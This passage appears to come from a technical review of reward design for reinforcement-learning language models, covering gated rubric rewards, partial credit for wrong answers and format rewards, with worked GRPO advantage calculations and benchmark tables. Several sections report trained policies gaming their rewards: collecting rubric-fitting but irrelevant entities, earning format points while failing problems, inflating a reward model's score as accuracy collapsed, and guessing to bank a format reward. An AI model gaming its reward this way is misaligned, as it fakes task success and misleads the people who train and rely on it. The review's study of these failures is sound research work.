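In LongTraceRL, removing the gate did much less damage. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,815 questions, each with about 128,000 tokens of text made up of the passages needed for the answer and many misleading documents that a search agent had found. The average score on five long-document benchmarks was 53.3 before training, 53.7 after answer-only training, 57.1 with the ungated rubric and 59.0 with the gated one. The ungated rubric therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the gated rubric's gain over answer-only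 training.

The remaining 1.9 points came mostly from two benchmarks. The gated model was 4.8 points ahead on AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions about long documents, and 5.3 ahead on MRCR, which tests whether a model can reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation. It was 0.7 ahead on a third benchmark, tied on a fourth and 1.4 behind on LongBench v2. Lin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the best one's scores, which adds some noise to small differences.

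The two studies' results may differ because they score overlong responses differently. C-GRPO gives them 0 even without the gate, which lowers the group's mean and puts wrong answers above it. The ungated formula in LongTraceRL has no separate rule that gives them 0, so fewer rollouts score below a wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues also say that the ungated reward biases training towards policies that raise their score by listing names from the documents without reasoning about them. Their training curves do not fit this explanation well. A policy that had learned to list names should have had higher rubric scores, but the ungated run had lower rubric scores than the gated run throughout, as well as lower answer accuracy. Its combined reward was higher because wrong answers also received rubric credit.

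The two experiments are also not independent. Three researchers worked on both, and the two methods share a reward formula and a default weight. Together they support using the gate for this kind of task, in which a question has a known chain of intermediate facts, more strongly than they support using it with rubrics in general. StructReward provides no evidence on this point because Li and colleagues never trained a model without the gate. Its models gained 3.6 to 4.4 points on average over their starting versions, but those gains also include the effects of supervised training and two kinds of auxiliary exercise.

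### How much weight to give the rubric

Both teams varied α on their 4B models while keeping the gate. A weight of 0 is answer-only training.

| Rubric weight α | BrowseComp, C-GRPO | Average of four benchmarks, C-GRPO | Average of five benchmarks, LongTraceRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 28.7 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 30.8 | 58.3 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 36.6 | 59.0 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 32.4 | 57.1 |

In both sweeps, a rubric weight of 0.3 gave the best average score, and every positive weight beat answer-only training on average. On BrowseComp, however, a weight of 0.1 did worse than no rubric, and 0.5 was nearly as good as 0.3. On GAIA, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score by 7.8 points. With one run per weight, the sweeps support a moderate value but cannot show that 0.3 is better than nearby values such as 0.2 or 0.4, which neither team tried.

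The teams attribute the decline at 0.5, in similar terms, to the rubric distracting the policy from finding the answer. The gate prevents the most obvious form of this, since a wrong answer earns 0 at any weight. However, a larger weight lowers the reward for correct answers with weak rubric scores. Suppose a group has six correct solutions that meet the whole rubric, one wrong answer, and one correct answer that meets none of the rubric. That last correct answer gets an advantage of +0.11 at a weight of 0.1, −0.41 at 0.3 and −0.90 at 0.5. A large weight can thus discourage a policy from giving correct answers when most of the group has done better on the rubric.

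The answer-only row also shows that the benefit of a given weight depends heavily on the rubric's quality, even when the formula is identical. A weight of 0.1 produced 4.6 points of LongTraceRL's 5.3-point gain, but only about a quarter of C-GRPO's gain.

### Ablations from a practitioner's log

Verma adopted gating after a plain sum of rewards failed. The search agent, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, received F₁ plus the auxiliary terms whether or not its answer was right. Around step 500, it answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9%, though the training reward was still about 0.50 and the agent was basing 88% of its answers on retrieved text. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off responses and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

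The agent kept earning credit for good search habits as its answers got worse, which a gate should prevent. Verma then trained versions with parts of the gated reward removed.

| Version | Reported result |
|---|---|
| F₁ alone, no auxiliary terms | Collapsed; made needless tool calls; stopped near step 600 |
| Auxiliary terms added without a gate | Kept training, but performed worse and declined |
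| Gate with a fixed weight instead of one that varies with F₁ | Worst of the reward-structure tests |

The book gives each version one row, with no score or number of repeated runs, so each verdict appears to rest on a single run. Verma labels the evidence for all three as strong. By the book's calculation, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 99. The first row may need fewer runs, because a collapse is easier to recognise than a small difference in accuracy. The other two rows compare performance, and one run each is far too few for that.

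The rows are also hard to reconcile, because the version with F₁ alone collapsed, yet Verma ranks the fixed gate as the worst. Further tests, which removed one auxiliary term at a time, are incomplete. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the tool-call penalty near step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

Even the finished agent's accuracy is uncertain. Verma evaluated the best gated version twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. The book does not resolve the discrepancy. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall in accuracy that led Verma to adopt the gate.

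The book's advice on which gate to use also varies. The chapter that introduces the soft gate warns against a hard 0-or-1 gate, while a later chapter credits the search agent's success to "full gating (hard)". A third chapter recommends a soft gate until the model sometimes succeeds, then a hard one. This last recommendation is the most useful because it bases the choice on how often the model answers correctly.

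### What the gate gives up

Under a strict gate, rubric scores can affect a GRPO update only if at least two rollouts in the group are correct. If every answer is wrong, every rollout gets a reward of 0, however much the attempts differ in quality. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, that rollout gets a reward between 0.7 and 1 and the other seven get 0, but GRPO's standardisation turns any positive reward into the same advantage of +2.65.

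Giving rubric credit only to correct answers severely limits the rubric's influence on hard questions. If each of eight rollouts has an independent 10% chance of being correct, 43% of groups contain no correct answer and another 38% contain exactly one. The rubric has no influence in either case, which together make up about 81% of groups. At a 50% success rate, the share falls to under 4%. The rubric therefore contributes least at the start of training on difficult tasks, when guidance on intermediate steps would be most valuable.

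Answer-only training has the same gap in all-wrong groups, so the gate doesn't make training worse there. The gate does discard the judge's scores for wrong answers, unless the recipe checks correctness first and calls the judge only for correct responses. C-GRPO cannot skip all of the calls for wrong answers, because its formula divides by the best rubric score in the whole group, including wrong answers. If it divided by the best score among correct answers instead, it would not need to score the wrong ones.

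Verma's remedies are to train on worked examples first, to use an answer score with partial credit, or to begin with easier questions. Zhang and colleagues used the first remedy, training on 832 imitation examples. E-GRPO, the third method in their comparison, instead gives wrong answers some credit for the entities the model found.

A gate also switches off penalties. In Verma's formula, the same multiplier applies to rewards and deductions, so an answer with an F₁ of 0 loses nothing for ten repeated searches. For agents that operate websites, the book therefore keeps some terms outside the gate, including penalties for unsafe actions, invalid tool calls and repeated actions.

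The gate's other main drawback is that every error in the answer check also affects the rubric credit. If the check rejects a correct answer, the response loses its rubric credit as well. Without the gate, an independent rubric score can soften a false rejection. Suppose four of eight answers are correct with full rubric scores, and the check rejects one of them. With the gate, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.77, the same as the four wrong answers. Without it, at α = 0.3 and with rubric scores of 0.3 for the wrong answers, the rejected answer would get −0.37 and the wrong ones −0.86.

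If the correctness check accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes eligible for rubric credit and, if well presented, can earn the full reward of 1. Both C-GRPO and LongTraceRL use a language model to judge correctness, so neither check is purely mechanical, although the word "verifiable" suggests otherwise. Zhang and colleagues manually audited the rubric decisions but not the correctness judgments.

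A gate also does not stop responses with the right answer from exploiting the rubric. Zhang and colleagues kept the gate but dropped the test that connects each statement to the final answer. The 4B agent's scores fell from 17.5, 24.7, 54.0 and 50.2 to 15.1, 20.8, 47.7 and 44.0. They found that the agent had learned to collect entities that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. Dropping the requirement to name every hidden entity lowered the scores less, to 16.5, 23.2, 50.7 and 46.6. The rubric determines which correct responses training favours, so its loopholes matter as much as they would without a gate.

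## Giving wrong answers partial credit without ranking them above correct ones

A strict gate provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group is wrong, even if some attempts came close. Some recipes therefore give wrong answers partial credit, with a limit meant to keep correct answers ranked higher. Two of the four recipes described here can still rank a failing response above a passing one.

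### Groups with no correct answer

In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. Nearly 45% of the groups of rollouts had no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end.

Sampling more rollouts helps little on the hardest problems. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and the attempts are independent, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Doubling the group to 16 only lowers that to 85%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point in training.

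It is less clear how much damage this does. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and a model's relative performance across checkpoints. But weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show that losing these groups hurt performance. According to *Beyond Variance* (2026), a group with identical rewards simply skips the update. This wastes computation, mostly on the hardest prompts. Partial credit is therefore useful only if it trains the model better than skipping the update would.

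### HERO's two ranges

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) proposed Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), which combines an answer check with a learned reward model for mathematics. HERO does not use a rubric.

1. A program checks each final answer and sorts the group into correct and wrong answers.
2. The reward model scores every rollout.
3. HERO rescales the scores within each set, so that the lowest score gets the bottom of a fixed range and the highest gets the top.

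$$u = \frac{s - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases}$$

Here s is the reward model's score for the rollout, s_low and s_high are the lowest and highest scores in the rollout's own set, and ε prevents division by zero. The rescaled score u therefore runs from 0 to about 1. For easily checked problems, α and β are both 0.05, so wrong answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges don't overlap as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

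Take a group of four rollouts:

| Answer | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Correct | 2 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 9 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

If the reward model's score were the only reward, the wrong answer scored 9 would get +0.87 and the correct answer scored 2 would get −0.87. HERO makes the wrong answer's reward negative and the correct answer's positive, but still uses the scores to rank answers within the correct and wrong groups.

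Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. Some of their tests had answers that are hard for a program to compare, such as a list of solutions that could appear in any order, so GPT-4o marked them. The scores below are averages over two of these tests.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Answer check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
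| Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

The much-quoted 66.3 came from training on problems that a program can check easily. HERO's lead was smallest when the training problems were hard to verify. Tao and colleagues explain that the checker seldom accepts an answer to these problems, so many groups consist entirely of rejected answers. Partial credit is supposed to help with such groups, so the simple version of the argument does not easily explain the small lead. The pattern was reversed for a second, weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, where HERO's lead was largest after training on hard-to-verify problems (34.6, against 30.9 for the reward model and 27.8 for the check).

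Another experiment used the easily checked problems and tested graded rewards for correct and wrong answers separately. Accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 problems, was 62.2% with no graded rewards, 65.2% with graded rewards for correct answers only, 68.4% for wrong answers only, and 73.2% for both. Grading wrong answers seems to have helped more than grading correct ones, but each score has a standard error of about three points because it comes from one attempt at each of the 250 problems.

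The separate ranges also matter. A plain weighted sum of the answer check and the reward model's score reached at most 61.4% on the same test across three weights, about the same as the check alone.

### A narrow range can still produce a large update

HERO's ranges keep wrong answers below correct ones only in groups that contain both. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and the reward model gives four of them a high score and four a low one. Their rewards are 0.05 and −0.05, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO then reinforces the four high-scoring wrong answers as strongly as it would correct answers in an evenly split group. Reducing α to 0.005 would not change these advantages, because α cancels just as a rubric's weight does when every answer is correct.

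If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the width of the range has almost no effect in groups where all answers are correct or all are wrong. This casts doubt on Tao and colleagues' suggestion to use wider ranges for data with many such groups, to add variation within them.

The same cancellation affects another part of HERO, a weight that multiplies all of a prompt's rewards and grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Adding this weight raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 69.4% to 73.2%, so the code probably applies it after standardisation, although the published formula applies it before.

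The width of the range matters when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. With eight rollouts and α at 0.05, every wrong answer in such a group gets a negative advantage. A wider range can give the best wrong answers a positive advantage.

### Crediting search agents for what they found

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a much wider range in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*. In one of their examples, the agent must name the director of the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director has completed most of the steps, yet answer-only GRPO gives it the same reward as an agent that found nothing.

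Their method, E-GRPO, uses the names that a program stored while building each synthetic question:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha\,\hat\gamma_i & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout breaks the format or exceeds a limit} \end{cases}$$

γ̂ is the share of stored names that appear word for word in the agent's reasoning, divided by the highest share in the group. It costs almost nothing to compute and needs no judge. With α at 0.3, the best setting they tried, a wrong answer earns at most 0.3.

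Suppose one of eight answers is correct, one is a near miss worth 0.3, and six found nothing. Their advantages are +2.53, +0.41 and −0.49, respectively. E-GRPO therefore encourages the near miss even though the group contains a correct answer. HERO's narrow range would prevent this.

Zhao and colleagues trained their agents to imitate 11,000 examples, then used 1,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

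| Model | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Imitation only | 31.7 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 37.3 |
| 7B | Answer-only GRPO | 33.0 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| 7B | E-GRPO | 36.9 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 42.0 |
| 30B | Imitation only | 45.0 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 43.7 |
| 30B | Answer-only GRPO | 47.6 | 12.3 | 25.7 | 45.3 |
| 30B | E-GRPO | 48.5 | 12.9 | 26.4 | 46.7 |

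E-GRPO scored higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. A stronger model should produce fewer all-wrong groups, which would explain why the larger model gained less, but individual differences below one point could also be chance. On seven simpler question-answering benchmarks, the 7B model trained on a local copy of Wikipedia averaged 64.2 with E-GRPO and 61.4 with answer-only GRPO. In the 30B runs, E-GRPO also led to fewer tool calls.

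Capping partial credit at a low value does not by itself make it safe. The ungated version of C-GRPO also capped the reward for wrong answers at 0.3, and it did worse than answer-only training.

### Factual and process criteria

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit with a rubric. Its method, RGR-GRPO, uses factual criteria for the final answer and intermediate results, and process criteria for the reasoning steps. OpenAI's o3 wrote the criteria from a reference solution, and Qwen3-32B judged whether each was met.

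$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response meets every factual criterion} \\ \dfrac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Process criteria count only when the response fails a factual one, so a response that meets every factual criterion gets full marks even if it reaches the answer in an unexpected way.

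This formula can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the rubric for 16/64 gives 2 points for stating the common factor 16, 4 for dividing top and bottom by it, and 4 for the answer 1/4, and that the first and last criteria are factual. A solution that divides both by 16 but miscalculates 64/16 as 3 earns 0.6, while the digit-cancelling solution, which has the right answer, earns 0.4. That order may be desirable for teaching sound reasoning, but it depends on the judge assessing the steps correctly. If the final answer were the rubric's only factual criterion, the digit-cancelling solution would earn 1.

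Bi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The full method also includes a rewrite when none of the first seven rollouts meets the whole rubric. The policy is given the criteria that the best rollout failed and rewrites that rollout, and the result becomes the eighth.

| Training | Average, 3B model | Average, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
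| Answer check only | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Overall rating by a judge | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Rubric reward | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Rubric reward and rewriting | 45.5 | 55.8 |

These averages cover 12 of the paper's 14 benchmarks. The other two test medicine and computer science, and the full method scored highest on both. The paper's headline gains over the answer check are relative improvements for the 7B model, ranging from 5.4% to 8.4% depending on the subject. In absolute terms, the average rose by 3.5 points.

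The rubric reward accounts for only 1.4 of those points, and the rewriting accounts for the rest. The rubric reward beat the answer check on nine of the 12 benchmarks and lost on three. Process criteria made up 72% of all criteria, but removing them lowered the 7B average by 0.2 points, so the benefit apparently comes mostly from checking intermediate results. Bi and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint, which adds some uncertainty to gaps this small.

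They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in partial credit produce only small updates, even when every answer is wrong.

### Keeping rule-breaking responses below the group average

Creative writing has no correct answer, but a prompt can still set rules, such as a maximum of 15 words. A reward model for writing may prefer a 16-word slogan. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, subtract a penalty from every response that breaks a rule and recalculate the penalty for each group. This changes the relative importance of rules and writing quality from one group to the next:

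$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that break a rule, r_max^vio is the highest writing score among those k, and γ is a chosen margin. The penalty places the highest-scoring rule-breaking response γ below the group mean after penalties, so all k of them get negative advantages.

In the RLMR team's example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5 and advantages of +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. The rule-breaking response now has a negative advantage, as RLMR guarantees, but it still outranks the weak response that follows the rules, which training discourages about twice as strongly.

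Its results for Qwen2.5-32B, the model with the most comparisons, are below. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the other two benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal-weight average | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
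| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training with only one reward lowered the quality that reward didn't measure. RLMR scored higher than the equal-weight average on all three benchmarks, and also did so with three other models, except for one ComplexBench score. Much of the writing gain came from a separate filter that discards uninformative groups and draws new prompts, but the instruction-following gains appeared without it. In a human comparison on 200 prompts, with ties allowed, RLMR beat the equal-weight average 33.5% of the time.

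The filter also removes every group in which all responses break a rule. In such a group n equals k, so the penalty formula would divide by zero. RLMR therefore helps when only some responses in a group break a rule, but it gives no training signal on prompts where all of them do.

### When partial credit is worth giving

| Method | Highest reward for a failing response | Can it outrank a passing one? | Signal when every response fails |
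|---|---|---|---|
| HERO, α = β = 0.05 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| E-GRPO, α = 0.3 | 0.3 | Only if the passing rollout breaks the format or a limit | Yes, if the shares of names found differ |
| RGR-GRPO | Just below 1 | Yes | Yes, if rubric scores differ |
| RLMR | γ below the group mean | Yes | No |

Partial credit is most worth adding when many groups contain only wrong answers, so a team should first measure how many do. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging, from the first training step, the share of groups with identical rewards. If few groups are all wrong, dropping them is simpler. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that replace such groups with new samples or predict which prompts to skip.

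The partial score must also reflect progress towards a correct answer, and the evidence that it does is indirect. In Zhao and colleagues' data, correct rollouts found more of the stored names than wrong ones on 1,939 questions, and wrong rollouts found more on 487. Tao and colleagues measured how often their reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one from the same group. The median across groups was 0.92, where 0.5 would be chance, but about one group in seven was between 0.4 and 0.6. Both tests compare correct answers with wrong ones, but in an all-wrong group the score has to rank wrong answers against each other, which is probably harder.

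A score that predicts correctness at the start can also stop doing so during training. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. HERO's answer check guards against this in mixed groups, but in all-wrong groups the reward model alone determines how answers are ranked.

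Giving partial credit to answers marked wrong can be more useful when the answer check is unreliable. On 750 responses to hard-to-verify problems, three rule-based checkers recognised between 10% and 68% of the correct answers. Some groups marked all wrong therefore contain correct answers, which a good reward model can pick out.

Without a trustworthy partial score, training can still use groups in which every answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues give lower rewards to the wrong answers that the policy was most confident in, which pushes it to try alternatives. They report better results than GRPO for two models, mainly on the harder problems. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks wrong answers by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those of correct ones. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) takes the prompts that the policy always gets wrong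 and trains it on a stronger model's correct solutions. This requires a stronger model that can solve those prompts, but it avoids making any wrong answer more probable.

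## Format checks as bonus, precondition or penalty

A format reward is the simplest kind of partial credit, because a response can earn it without getting anything else right. Training recipes include one partly so that the checker can find the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, the policy had to put its final answer to a math problem in a specified place, such as a box. Tool calls need stricter formatting, because a program must parse each call before running it.

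A strict format check can reject most of a model's correct answers. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 52,964 problems from Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small vision-language model. The training reward accepted only answers written as "Answer: X" and marked 3.5% of the responses correct. Grading the same responses by meaning raised the figure to 43.4%, so roughly nine in ten correct answers had received no reward.

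### What each design pays

The designs differ in what a wrong answer gains from good formatting and what a correct answer loses from bad formatting.

An additive bonus rewards format independently of correctness. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) adds 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the required structure, so a well-formatted wrong answer scores 1 out of 2. A misformatted correct answer also scores 1 if the correctness check can still extract it. The format rule requires at least 100 characters of reasoning to stop the policy from skipping straight to the answer.

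When format is a precondition, a correct answer is rewarded only if it is in the right format. *What Broke & Why* recommends multiplying the format and correctness rewards instead of adding them, after a model learned to collect format points while failing the problems. With multiplication, a well-formatted wrong answer and a misformatted correct one both receive 0. Some recipes combine a precondition with a bonus. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a response receives 0.1 for the right format, and only then can it receive another 1 for a correct answer. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) uses the same condition but gives 1 instead of 0.1 for format, so a well-formatted wrong answer receives ten times as much reward.

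The third design gives an unreadable answer a negative score, for example −1, with 0 for a readable wrong answer and 1 for a readable correct one.

Suppose a group of eight contains all four combinations of correctness and format, and the additive check can read every answer. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Number | Bonus of 1 | Precondition | Precondition and bonus of 0.1 | Unreadable answers get −1 |
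|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 2 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.72 | +1.44 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.68 | −1.12 |
| Wrong, right format | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.47 | +0.16 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 2 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.68 | −1.12 |

In this group, the negative score makes well-formatted wrong answers slightly more probable because so many other rollouts score below zero. The small bonus avoids this increase and still gives well-formatted wrong answers a higher score than unreadable ones.

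Replacing the format bonus with a penalty makes no difference on its own. If a recipe subtracts 1 for bad formatting but still adds 1 for a correct answer, every reward is 1 lower than with a 1-point bonus for good formatting, and GRPO removes this difference when it subtracts the mean. The negative score matters only when an unreadable answer also gets no correctness reward, as in the last column.

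The designs also differ when every answer is wrong. If half the rollouts have the right format, the pure precondition gives no signal, while the other three designs give advantages of +1 and −1, even with a bonus of only 0.1. These advantages help a policy that rarely produces a readable answer, although the update then trains only format.

There is little evidence on which design works best. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, reports that simple additive format rewards often did best and that complicated rules could reduce accuracy. One rule, meant to stop responses from ending in gibberish, allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer and caused training to collapse early.

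### A reward table for small models

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) published a complete additive reward in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems.

| Component | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | The final answer matches |
| Tag count | 0.5 | All required tags and sections are present |
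| Numeric answer | 0.5 | The response contains a numeric answer |
| Format | 0.5 | The output has the expected structure |
| Reasoning present | 0.1 | The reasoning block is not empty |
| Answer present | 0.1 | The answer block is not empty |

A perfect response scores 3.7, and a wrong answer in the right format scores 1.7, or 46% of the maximum. The structural rewards overlap, so a response without tags probably loses four of them, worth 1.2 in total. If the correctness check can still extract a correct answer from a response without tags, that response scores about 2.5, which is more than the well-formatted wrong one.

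Once every rollout has the right format, the 1.7 cancels out of the advantages. In a group of four with one correct answer, the rewards are 3.7, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.7, and the advantages are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for the others. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages. Earlier in training, a group might contain four wrong answers, one fully formatted and the others with only a number. Their rewards are 1.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, so the well-formatted wrong answer is reinforced as strongly as the correct answer was in the first group.

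The structural rewards also make the average reward a poor guide to accuracy. A policy that always uses the right format and is correct half the time averages 2.7, while one that is correct 90% of the time but never uses tags averages about 2.3. Ghosh and colleagues found this kind of mismatch on GSM8K, where the 7B model earned the highest reward but the 1.5B model was the most accurate. Missing tags may explain it, since the 1.5B model rarely produced well-formed tags in their coding experiments, but the paper does not report the GSM8K rewards by component.

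For code, correctness was worth 1.0 and the other rewards totaled 2.1, including 1.0 for avoiding trivial solutions. A program that failed its tests could therefore outscore one that passed. But doubling the correctness reward for the 4B model changed little. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks, while the share solved within five attempts fell on two of them. Limiting training to the first and last two layers had already recovered most of the performance lost on two of those benchmarks.

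### When the format is a tool call

*Atlas* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions by passing work to other language models and to tools such as a calculator, a Python interpreter and web search. The format term in the reward is 0 if the whole trajectory follows the rules and −1 otherwise. Every tag must be closed, every call must name a model and a tool that exist, and the number of calls must match the number of results returned. A correct answer adds 1, so a correct answer with one malformed call gets 0, the same as a well-formatted wrong answer.

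A third term subtracts 0.15 if the policy chooses a model other than the best one for the task. For two of the three training sets, GPT-4o decided which model was best, so this reward uses a judge but no rubric. Wu and colleagues removed the format and selection terms one at a time. The scores are percentages.

| Version | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AMC | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
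| Before training | 36.4 | 13.3 | 32.5 | 53.0 |
| All three rewards | 59.4 | 43.3 | 67.5 | 85.4 |
| No selection reward | 56.3 | 36.7 | 65.0 | 82.3 |
| No format reward | 53.3 | 33.3 | 55.0 | 78.0 |

Removing the format reward lowered the average by 6.1 points, about twice the 3.1 points lost without the selection reward. All ten scores fell, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because nearly half of it comes from three mathematics tests with 100 problems in total, and the fall on AIME 2024 amounts to three problems. Wu and colleagues used PPO, so the result does not show what effect the −1 would have after GRPO's rescaling.

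They attribute the drop to malformed calls that cause failures later in the trajectory. A failed call leaves the policy without the tool's output, so the format reward was teaching it to operate its tools. In plain question answering, a missing tag need not affect the reasoning, and the format reward seems to matter much less. *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in videos, found almost identical training curves with and without a format reward, because its starting model already used the tags. *TPRU* (2026) reports only a marginal drop without the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of images.

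An explicit format reward can do harm even when the model uses tools. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to inspect. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped inspecting frames, because guessing immediately was a safe way to earn the format reward.

Suppose a correct answer and a valid format each earn a reward of 1. A guess always has a valid format and is right 25% of the time, so guessing earns 1.25 on average. An attempt to use a tool has a valid format half the time. If valid attempts give the right answer 60% of the time and invalid ones earn nothing, using the tool earns 0.8 on average. Without the format reward, guessing earns 0.25 and using the tool earns 0.3, so adding the format reward makes guessing score higher than using the tool.

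FrameThinker dropped the format reward because an invalid action already ended the attempt with no accuracy reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) makes the same argument for a model that reasons in rounds, where a program must extract a summary from each round to start the next. In both cases, correct formatting is already a precondition for continuing the task.

*MEM1* (2025) tested a format penalty on an agent that answers two questions in one task. When the agent misused a tag, the program ended its turn and subtracted 1 from its reward. Training converged faster than with the answer reward alone, but the final exact-match score was 0.466 instead of 0.709. The penalised agent also wrote less, and its context peaked at an average of 515 tokens instead of 640. *MEM1* hypothesises that the agent learned the syntax quickly and then explored too few ways of reasoning.

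An explicit format reward may help a policy that rarely completes a valid call, because the answer reward has few successes to reinforce. If the policy can already make valid calls, the same format reward may mainly discourage risky calls. This difference could reconcile these results with Atlas, but testing it would require running the same recipe on policies with different starting abilities.

### Better formatting or better reasoning

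Because the answer check reads only certain places, accuracy can rise when a model merely learns where to write its answer. In Ghosh and colleagues' example, a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, the untrained 4B model correctly worked out 9 × 2 = 18 but ended with "1}", which the check read as 1. After training, it wrote $18. On another problem, training corrected an arithmetic mistake in the 7B model, and each change counts equally as one more correct answer.

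Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported gain is of the first kind. Lyu took released models trained with verifiable rewards, generated answers from them and from their untrained versions, and scored the same outputs twice. The first scoring used answer-extraction programs copied from public code, most of which look in the box first. The second used a single program that also accepts answers stated in the text. If the gain is g_rep under the first scoring and g_fix under the second, then

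$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

On 500 multiple-choice science questions, one model gained 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but 9.8 when answers stated outside the box counted too, so format accounted for 68% of the gain. Across 46 comparisons of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, counting unboxed answers reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, a pooled format share of 82%. The share was 77% when other language models checked a sample of the responses in place of the program that accepted unboxed answers.

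The four-fifths share does not apply to all gains from reinforcement learning. On mathematics, where both versions of each model already boxed nearly every answer, the format gain was close to zero for programs that read only the box. A 32-billion-parameter pair had a format share of 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The share also depends on the program. The gain was only 1.0 point, instead of 30.6, when the same outputs were scored with a third program that also picks up letters from the text.

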